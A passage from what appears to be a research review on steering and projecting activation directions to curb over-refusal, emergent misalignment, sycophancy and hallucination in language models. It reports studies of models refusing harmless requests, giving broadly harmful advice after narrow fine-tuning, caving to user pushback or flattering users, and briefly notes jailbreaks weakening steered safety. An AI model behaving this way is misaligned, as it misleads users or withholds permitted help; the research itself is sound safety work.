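If mistaken refusals had their own direction, a global edit might remove them and leave correct refusals intact. There is some encouraging evidence for a separate direction in Gemma. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that the model answered with harmless prompts that it refused to get one direction, and with harmful prompts that it refused to get another. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10.

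But the direction for mistaken refusals differed between data sets. The direction from XSTest had a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the one from a larger collection, although XSTest supplied only 23 mistaken refusals.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, traced some of this variation to the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks that involved alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Inside the model, mistaken refusals lay close to answered prompts for the same task, and the direction from one group to the other differed by task. The directions for correct refusals were much more uniform across tasks, with a single direction accounting for about 80% of the variation among them.

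Removing the general refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but it reduced correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. An edit that depended on the task did better on both counts, eliminating mistaken refusals and leaving correct refusals at 30%, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals. The evidence on mistaken refusals is also limited to 48 examples from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation.

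Emotional wording is another cause of over-refusal. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma et al., 2026) added a first-person statement of feeling before ordinary requests without changing the task. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3 8B. With 128 harmless requests per model, that is about five more refusals in Llama and about 21 more in Qwen3. The emotional statements did not consistently increase refusals of harmful requests.

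The researchers estimated how emotional wording changes refusal-related latents, and steered against the average change. This reduced refusal of harmless emotional requests to 7.3% in both models. In Llama, steering at matched strength along a single general refusal direction reduced it only to 17.2%. After the first edit, Llama still complied with none of the harmful requests. In Qwen3, harmful compliance rose from 0.5% to 2.1%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. The first edit was also a fixed vector, but it came from a comparison that isolated the cause of this failure, and the researchers applied it only to emotional requests.

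An edit for over-refusal can also look safe on ordinary tests and fail when the inputs change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the edits made the models more willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To protect correct refusals, the researchers included examples of them when fitting the edits. This mostly worked on plain harmful requests, where changes in the models' safety scores ranged from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 5.

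The researchers then put jailbreaks, texts written to get around a model's safety training, in front of the harmful requests. All 20 combinations of method and model now scored 5 to 30 percentage points lower on safety than the unedited models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the score fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%. In plots of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This may explain the lower scores, since an edit that encourages the model to answer harmless requests is likely to affect jailbreak requests too.

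Goyal and Daumé found a similar weakness in edits meant to reduce one form of hallucination, in which a model ignores a supplied document that contradicts what it learned in training. The edited models followed the document more often and still answered well from memory when they had no document, but they were also more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading text.

### A direction for misalignment

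The argument against global edits for refusal depends on refusal being right for some requests. A general tendency to give harmful advice is different because nobody wants it on any input. If a single direction represented that tendency, removing it everywhere could make sense.

Researchers can produce such a tendency by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small data set. A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice, for example, may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. This effect, called emergent misalignment, provides the strongest case for a global direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction in each of several models fine-tuned on different data. Most pairs of these directions had cosines above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*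 (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). A direction from one model could also suppress misaligned behaviour in another.

The shared structure may exist before the harmful training begins. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5 14B identical answers in two settings, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a rank-4 subspace for each of four subject areas. Pairs of these subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random subspaces.

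Nadaf then projected the shared subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. This is an impressive result for a fixed projection, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the projection did not separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment. Timing also mattered, since three attempts to remove the misalignment by editing the weights after fine-tuning failed.

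*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for shared components instead of shared directions. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they picked the five attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) that moved activations most along that copy's misalignment direction. Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies.

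Replacing the outputs of the five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model, and from 42% to 11% in the sports model, without reducing coherence. The heads clearly contributed to the misalignment, but a good deal of it remained after the replacement. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so the exact rates are uncertain.

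The shared direction has limits, too. Li and colleagues pointed out that the high cosines all come from data sets of people asking for advice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. But the medical direction was almost at right angles to one from training on insecure code (average cosine −0.04). Format seems to account for some of the difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as programming tasks with the same content and trained Qwen2.5 32B on it, the new direction had an average cosine of only 0.46 with the one from the original advice.

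Projecting out the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Projecting out its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but projecting out the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Since the two directions were nearly at right angles, the second edit left the medical direction almost intact. It removed something else, perhaps something that had been suppressing misaligned answers.

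Behavioural tests point to a similar dependence on the kind of task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment transfers fairly evenly across subject areas but much less across tasks, such as tutoring and giving critiques. Maskey and colleagues found that over-refusal also varied by task. When researchers collect examples for a global edit, varying the tasks may therefore matter more than varying the topics.

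Some harmful behaviour stays within one subject area. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was good in its own setting. One data set encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users, where it was harmful. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers to such privacy questions from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

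A data set on choosing farm animals by sex had an even larger effect on questions about equality between men and women: the rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. Yet on the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Researchers who used those questions to look for a misalignment direction would have had almost no examples of the failure.

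## Sycophancy: agreement, praise and the problem of removing only the bad kind

Like refusal, agreement is right on some inputs and wrong on others. A projection can therefore remove sycophantic agreement without removing the rest only if an additional signal in the model distinguishes it. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the two kinds of agreement have separate directions, and that praise has a third.

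### Separate directions for agreement and praise

They sorted answers by whether the user's claim is true and whether the model agrees with it. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. If the user says 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement. The other two categories are correct disagreement (the user says 5, the model says 6) and incorrect disagreement (the user says 6, the model says 5). Praise can accompany any of the four. To make it clearly undeserved, they described the user in the prompts as a Caltech mathematics professor, who would find the subtraction trivial.

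The researchers kept only questions whose answers the model knew. It had to answer a neutral version of the question correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts, and give the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other. The questions came from arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual statements. The researchers recorded activations at the end of each answer and, for each behaviour, computed the difference between its mean activation and the mean for all other examples.

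In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers. They began to diverge around layer 10, reached a similarity of about 0.07 by layer 25, and moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Four other models of 4 to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, classifying with these directions separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but mislabelled about half of the genuine agreement as sycophantic. In late layers, it labelled more than 92% of each kind of agreement correctly.

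The researchers then steered along each direction, one layer at a time. The table gives the change in the target behaviour in percentage points, with the largest side effect on the other two behaviours in brackets, both averaged over all layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
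| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The evidence for separating praise from agreement looks strong. The evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement is weaker than these numbers suggest, because after the filter the unsteered model already agreed with practically every true claim and no false ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. But steering a general tendency to agree would have had the same effects. Increasing it would have raised only sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement was already near its maximum, and reducing it would have lowered only genuine agreement.

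The low cosine is ambiguous too, because two directions can have a cosine of 0 even when both contain the same agreement signal. In the earlier example, one entry represents agreement and the other a false claim, and no entry represents the combination. Sycophantic agreement is (1, 1), genuine agreement (1, 0), correct disagreement (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0). If the four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives (2/3, 2/3) for sycophantic agreement and (2/3, −2/3) for genuine agreement, and their cosine is 0. In early layers, before the model has computed whether the claim is false, only the first entry would differ and the cosine would be 1.

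Projecting out the sycophantic direction in this example changes genuine agreement from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which halves the signal for justified agreement. So a cosine near zero does not guarantee that a projection will preserve the good behaviour.

### Tests on harder questions

A better test needs a model that is sometimes sycophantic to begin with. The SycophancyEval benchmark includes questions about common misconceptions, such as whether there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation from the user in 49.8% of its answers before steering and 45.3% after steering against the sycophantic direction. Genuine agreement went from 6.2% to 6.0%, but it was so rare at the start that the test could not have shown much damage.

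Steering the other way is more informative. It raised agreement with misinformation to 52.7% but left genuine agreement at 6.3%, even though steering along the genuine direction raised that to 9.1%. A single agreement signal would not easily explain this difference. However, the effects are small, and the test was not limited to facts the model knows, so some of the remaining errors may come from ignorance.

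In SYCON-Bench, another benchmark, the user keeps pressing a false assumption over a longer conversation. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement. Neither direction affected praise.

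Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out all the directions they had found for one behaviour, up to nine, and scored the activations again. The scores for that behaviour fell to about chance, while the other two behaviours remained easy to detect in later layers. That drop was almost guaranteed, because the scoring direction lies inside the subspace they removed. They examined the model's answers after a projection only while also steering the model, so they did not measure how much sycophancy remains after projection alone.

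### When an edit also weakens true agreement

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a much less selective sycophancy direction. Buchan asked Llama 3 8B about both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user thinks in one prompt that cats are better pets than dogs, and in another that dogs are better. A model that agrees with both is probably following the user. On seven topics, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, and 93% of the time on average.

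Buchan steered at layer 8 along the difference in means from agreement to disagreement. Agreement on the seven topics fell to 9%. But agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by about a fifth, to 72%, which a test with only false statements would not have shown.

Steering with the direction reduced agreement with opinions far more than agreement with facts, so it was not a uniform push towards "no". Buchan could predict the loss from the unedited model's behaviour. Across 12 new topics, the lower of that model's two agreement rates on a topic had a correlation of 0.84 with the effect of steering. This may be because a model has more support for a well-known fact than for a preference it has just adopted to agree with a friend.

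The effect also depended on the prompt. The main experiment used a prompt that described the model as a friend having a casual conversation. Without that description, agreement on a sample of the sycophantic topics was only 5% before any edit. Steering at half strength lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% without the description, but only from 100% to 97% with it. Each figure comes from about 30 answers, so these are rough estimates. Even so, this is a bad sign for a global edit, which would apply in both settings and might do the most harm where there is almost no sycophancy to correct.

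The two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces of the model's activations. The subspaces had a similarity of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering direction had roughly a third of its squared length in each subspace. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be detectable in activations even if editing them can't control it.

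The conclusion that sycophancy is readable needs some caution. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as pets, seasons and drinks, while the factual topics came from science and history. This difference in subject matter could separate the subspaces even if the model had no signal for sycophancy.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model probably does not explain the conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found selective effects in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Buchan's model, although Buchan ran a compressed version, which may have slightly altered the activations. The layer could explain part of the conflict, since layer 8 is early and the first study found the two kinds of agreement nearly aligned in early layers. But Buchan's direction was also unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

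The way each study built its direction seems more important. Buchan compared agreement with disagreement, so the resulting direction had to include agreement in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with a mixture that included genuine agreement, which cancels some of what the two kinds of agreement share. The studies also steered from different starting points. Buchan reduced agreement from a high level, where a loss of justified agreement is easy to see. Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly increased sycophancy when justified agreement was already as high as it could go.

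Buchan also read the activations at a different point, just before the answer, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at its end, after the model had processed its own reply. Their AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic was 0.97 at the last token but 0.68 two tokens earlier, and on factual claims it was 1.00 and 0.56. A signal that is clear only once the answer is complete may be a record of what the model did, in which case removing it would change little.

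Finally, the studies used "sycophancy" for different behaviours. Nearly all of Buchan's sycophantic topics were matters of opinion, with no correct answer and so no false claim for the model to detect. The other study used claims that the model could identify as false. Whether the two forms share a direction seems to vary between models.

### Giving in on facts and on opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two-turn conversations in which the model gave in to user pushback with those in which it did not. Before the pushback, the model had corrected a false claim in the factual set and taken a neutral position in the opinion set.

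In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84, and a probe trained on either set worked well on the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11, and a probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on facts but only 0.61 on opinions. If the two directions are equally long, then by the earlier formula for two contexts, projecting out their average would leave about 8% of each direction's squared length in Gemma and about 56% in Llama. The same global edit could therefore remove nearly all of the signal in one model and miss about half of it in another.

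They steered Llama with one vector from the combined data, then with two separate vectors at independently chosen strengths. The lowest sycophancy rates were 11% on facts and 14% on opinions with the combined vector, and 9% and 7% with the separate vectors. Adding two fixed vectors at one layer is the same as adding their sum, so the second method is still a global edit. The gain came from a better mixture of the two vectors, and perhaps partly from having more settings to choose from.

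The results for smaller models are less encouraging. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged the models' correct answers to trivia questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B switched to a wrong answer 42% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 43%. In a pilot with 52 examples, a difference-in-means direction in the activations before the second answer seemed to predict whether Qwen would give in, with an AUROC of 0.81. On questions not used to compute the direction, the AUROC was 0.53.

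With more data, the best results were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, and the Llama result was no better than shuffled labels could produce. The same method detected whether the user had pushed back with an AUROC of 1.00, so it could find a direction when there was one. The models are far smaller than those in the other studies, and a signal might appear later, during the answer. But the pilot shows that a few dozen examples can easily make a direction seem to exist when it doesn't.

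The kind of pressure also mattered, but differently for each model. Qwen gave in more often to "Are you sure?" than to an upset user (50% against 38%), while Llama gave in more often to the upset user (52% against 38%). Aamir and Bin Adil also found that grading answers by searching for the correct word missed many failures. For example, the reply "it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, even though the model has abandoned it. This error lowered the measured rate of giving in by 18 to 24 percentage points.

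A probe can also detect a behavior accurately in activations where steering works poorly. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports results from probes trained on the same kind of reversal in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering along its direction had weak and erratic effects. Steering a small set of attention heads worked better, reducing the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

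These heads attended especially to the user's expression of doubt. Their directions overlapped little with truthfulness directions that other researchers had found, which fits with evidence that some truth probes miss sycophantic lying. The edit was still global, but it acted before the heads' outputs merged into the residual stream. Buchan suggests that this merging may be why a residual-stream edit fails to distinguish sycophantic from factual agreement.

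Small changes in the training examples can matter as much as the location. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three difference-in-means vectors for giving in on multiple-choice questions. The most effective vector came from answers that began with an explicit statement, such as an apology for the mistake or a refusal to change the answer. This vector also kept the steered text the most coherent.

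### Different motives for agreeing

People agree with each other out of warmth, ambition or fear of conflict. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether a model distinguishes these modes of sycophancy. They gave 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma 2 9B and told it to play a warm person, an ingratiating one, an anxious one who avoids conflict, or a balanced one.

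From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the sycophantic modes perfectly. Another model that read only the answers, and chose among these four roles and a fifth that resisted sycophancy, was right 57.8% of the time. The probes may have scored perfectly by detecting the instructions, which were different for each role. The researchers therefore wrote 80 situations without a role, and a new probe separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the content of the situations also differed between modes. For example, anxious replies went with a hostile colleague and ingratiating ones with a chance of promotion. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have recognised the situation rather than the mode.

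The modes shared a main axis, which accounted for about 40% of the shift away from the balanced role, and differed in smaller components. This would explain how a single vector can increase or reduce sycophancy in general without distinguishing its forms. Adding eight directions for the ingratiating mode to the activations of the balanced role reproduced 98% of the ingratiating mode's effect. The same method reproduced only 40% of the conflict-avoiding mode's effect, and this result varied widely.

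Removing the directions had much less effect. Projecting up to 32 of them out of one layer at the last token changed the next-word probabilities at most 7% as much as deleting the layer's whole output would have. The model apparently had other ways to carry the same information, perhaps because later layers could still read the role's description from earlier tokens. A behaviour therefore does not always depend on a direction that can produce it. The experiment measured changes in word probabilities, not how often the model was sycophantic after the projection.

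The same researchers had earlier suggested, in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), that sycophancy could be built from personality traits. One proposed formula is the direction for agreeableness minus the direction for conscientiousness. If such formulas held, an edit could adjust only the traits responsible. The first results, from four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, gave this formula little support. Sycophancy aligned most closely with extraversion and hardly at all with conscientiousness. However, these results only measured cosine similarity between directions, and the researchers had not yet tested whether adding or removing the traits changes behaviour.

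### Ready-made personas

Directions not designed for sycophancy can also reduce it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) takes vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from an existing library and compares them with a targeted vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant.

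The test used philosophical questions with two answers, one of which matched the user's stated opinion. On average, three critical roles reduced the model's preference for the matching answer 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen3 32B. The table shows roughly how often the models still chose the matching answer.

| Vector added | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
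| None | 60% | 84% |
| Targeted | 51% | 63% |
| Skeptic | 50% | 66% |
| Devil's Advocate | 51% | 67% |
| Judge | 50% | 80% |

A model that ignored the user's opinion would choose the answer matching it about half the time, so Gemma had little measurable sycophancy left. But a broken model would also score about 50%, which is why the researchers checked separately for broken output.

The role vectors must have reduced sycophancy mostly by some means other than moving activations along the targeted direction. At the layer where the researchers added them, their cosines with that direction were below 0.17 in absolute value. The targeted direction points towards sycophancy, and in Gemma the critical roles had zero or positive cosines with it. Adding these roles therefore moved activations slightly towards sycophancy along that direction, if at all, yet sycophancy fell. In Qwen the cosines were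 negative but no larger than about 0.11 in absolute value, so the roles moved activations at most about a ninth as far along the targeted direction as the targeted vector did.

The two kinds of vector might still converge in later layers, as the different refusal directions seem to do. But several results look more like a general effect of steering. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced the preference for the user's answer, by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the critical roles. Two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models, but only when the researchers steered towards them in Gemma and away from them in Qwen. Roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably make the models more sycophantic.

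In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, so disturbance alone cannot explain the results there. It is plausible that the model became more critical in manner, but the experiments do not establish this. They also do not show whether the model still agreed with users who were right. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen stated the correct fact in all 16 factual tests, but a model can do that and still begin by disagreeing with a user who is right.

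### What a fixed edit can be expected to do

The evidence supports using a global edit against one specific form of sycophancy, such as giving in to pushback on facts, in a model where tests show it works. It gives no reason to expect the same edit to reduce flattery, and whether the edit also reduces sycophancy about opinions depends on the model. Most of these results come from steering, so a permanent projection would need its own tests.

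Those tests should include cases where the user is right to object. When Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma's answers, it changed 21% of all answers from correct to incorrect, but also 11% from incorrect to correct. An edit that makes a model keep its answer whenever it is challenged would prevent both kinds of change.

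## Whether truth and hallucination share one direction across tasks

Hallucination looks like a better target for a global edit than refusal or agreement, which are sometimes right, because nobody wants a model to state falsehoods as fact. The obvious direction to try is the one that separates true statements from false ones. But an edit along it can work across tasks only if the same direction distinguishes true from false in history, arithmetic and medicine.

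Some experiments record a model's activations as it processes a finished statement, while others record them at the end of an answer the model writes itself. The two methods can give very different directions. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions, and a probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.943. In a pilot with 817 answers that the model had written itself, the difference-in-means direction from the supplied answers had an AUROC of only 0.477. Its cosine with the direction from the model's own answers was about −0.10.

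### Probes that fail on other tasks

The best-known case for task-specific directions is *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), which studied models' own answers to questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers trained one probe per dataset to tell right answers from wrong ones. The main results are for Qwen2.5 7B, and two other small models behaved similarly.

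Probes for the three general knowledge datasets worked on each other's datasets, but most other pairs transferred poorly. Most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5. The highest, above 0.7, was between the probes for two of the general knowledge datasets.

The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the activation's 3,584 entries. These were about as accurate, yet for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of their entries. This low overlap is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears, because a sparse probe chooses somewhat arbitrarily among entries that carry similar information. When Lee and colleagues repeated such a selection on different parts of the same data, the resulting top-20 lists had only 4 entries in common.

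In a stricter test, Azizian and colleagues tried to rebuild one task's direction from the other six. They used labelled examples from that task to find the weighted sum of the six other probes that worked best on it, but this sum still did worse than a probe trained on the task directly. A new probe trained on the other six datasets together also did worse. A larger classifier, with 16 small expert networks and a component that chose among them for each input, did worse too, so the simplicity of linear probes was probably not the cause.

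However, one linear probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the seven separate probes. Adding up the separate probes worked about equally well. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the directions are nearly at right angles, since overlapping probes would have interfered with one another. The earlier example, with failures along e1 in one context and e2 in another, shows how one probe can work across different directions, because e1 + e2 detects both failures even though they have nothing in common.

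Removing such a direction is much less effective than reading it. By the formula for pooled directions, if seven directions are equally long and at right angles, the projection leaves 86% of each one's squared length. The formula applies to differences in means, so it is only an illustration for Azizian and colleagues' probes. It is better suited to Lee and colleagues' data, where the differences in means for three datasets had pairwise cosines of about 0.12, which would leave about 59%. Within each dataset, removing the difference in means cut detection to chance, as expected from the LEACE proof.

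*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks, and a similar pattern appears in individual neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the feed-forward neurons of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 when they applied a classifier to a different subject. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including mistakes in judging the sentiment of financial news or spotting security flaws in code. Those errors may have little to do with inventing facts, so poor transfer to them is weaker evidence about hallucination in that narrower sense.

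### Detectors that recognise the task

Some hallucination detectors seem to transfer badly because they never learned to detect hallucination. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied material. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions, writing summaries, and turning structured data into text. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

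The researchers tested a rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct. Its AUROC was 0.71, against 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a leading detector based on model internals. A linear probe reached 0.80 on the whole collection but only 0.64 to 0.69 within individual tasks. Another probe identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly from the activations, probably because those prompts use a distinctive data format.

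Because hallucination rates differ between tasks, the pooled direction also captures differences between the tasks themselves, as He and colleagues' formula predicts. A projection fitted to all of RAGTruth could therefore damage the model's handling of structured data without making its answers more faithful.

Dubanowska and colleagues then applied detectors fitted to RAGTruth to SQuAD, a collection of reading comprehension questions, and got AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, close to chance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports much better transfer from the same training collection, with AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on questions from another benchmark, HaluEval, though transfer to dialogue and summaries was weaker. These probes use the activations of a model that processes the finished answer and need not be the one that wrote it. They may be detecting a mismatch between the answer and its source, in which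 case removing their direction would not necessarily stop a model from making the mistake.

### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

Poor transfer also does not prove that a general truth direction is missing. A probe trained on one task uses whatever separates right from wrong in that task, which may be a mixture of general and task-specific signals. Ying and colleagues therefore propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in a few, and others that work in only one.

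Researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For instance, "A triangle has three sides" is a definitional truth, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a fictional one. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

Surface wording probably doesn't explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits Marks and Tegmark's probes, which were trained on statements about cities and their negations. The probes classified negated statements about Spanish translations with accuracies of 96% and 99%. A classifier given the words of the statements instead of the activations scored 50%.

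However, the probes for the five truth types did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the sycophantic set, the model abandons its own answer to a science question and adopts the answer of a user who claims expertise. In the comparison cases, the user gives the same answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement.

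In the other set, called expectation-inverted, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as the lie. If the activations recorded only literal truth, an ordinary truth probe would rank nearly every pair in this set backwards. The AUROC was instead 0.55, which suggests that the request itself changed the signal. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it partly reversed true and false.

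Yet a single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Azizian and colleagues got a similar result with seven datasets but drew the opposite conclusion. Both teams found that training on varied data gives a direction that works across that data. They disagree about whether to call it a general truth direction or a sum of specific ones, which hardly matters for detection. Training on varied data doesn't guarantee that the direction will work on a new kind of falsehood, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector could miss one.

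The geometry also depends on the model's training. Probes from four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which have not been trained as chat assistants. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59. Chat training may have moved sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, so a direction found in a base model may work less well in the assistant built from it.

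### Comparing probes by the scores they give

The low cosines between truth probes are partly an artefact of the measure. Llama 70B's activations have 8,192 entries, but nearly all the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Probe weights along the remaining directions hardly affect any score, yet an ordinary cosine gives them full weight. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a covariance-weighted version, known as Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

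cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weight vectors of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test examples.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and the probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −99/101, or about −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Their covariance-weighted cosine is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, because the second entry barely varies and the probes therefore give almost the same scores.

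For each pair of datasets, the researchers compared a probe trained on the first with one trained on the second, and measured the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. The covariance-weighted cosine between the probes linearly predicted this AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship between AUROC and covariance-weighted cosine is nearly linear. Both depend on s, the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples divided by the spread of scores within each class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed and the classes are equally common, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a probe trained on the test task separates the classes almost perfectly, the covariance-weighted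 cosine with that probe is close to s/√(4 + s²).

| s | Covariance-weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. This linear relationship held in three models, at several layers and on 24 datasets, including some unrelated to truth, with R² above 0.93. The ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. The fit was worse for difference-in-means directions (R² of 0.79) and in simulations with very unequal classes (0.84).

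The close fit is less surprising than it appears, because a probe that separates the test classes almost perfectly gives scores that nearly match the true labels. Correlating another probe's scores with these is therefore almost the same as checking that probe against the labels. Calculating the cosine also requires labelled examples from the new task, which one could use to measure transfer directly.

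The better measure explains how two probes can transfer despite a low ordinary cosine similarity. Azizian and colleagues measured AUROC directly, so the failures they observed still stand. The measure doesn't show how much of one task's signal would remain after projecting out another task's direction, because that depends on which component the projection removes and how later layers use the rest.

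### Separating general directions from specific ones

Ying and colleagues used Stratified INLP, their staged variant of INLP, to find both general and domain-specific directions. They first ran five rounds of INLP on all domains together, which gave five orthogonal general directions. The first direction's classification accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on an insider-trading test.

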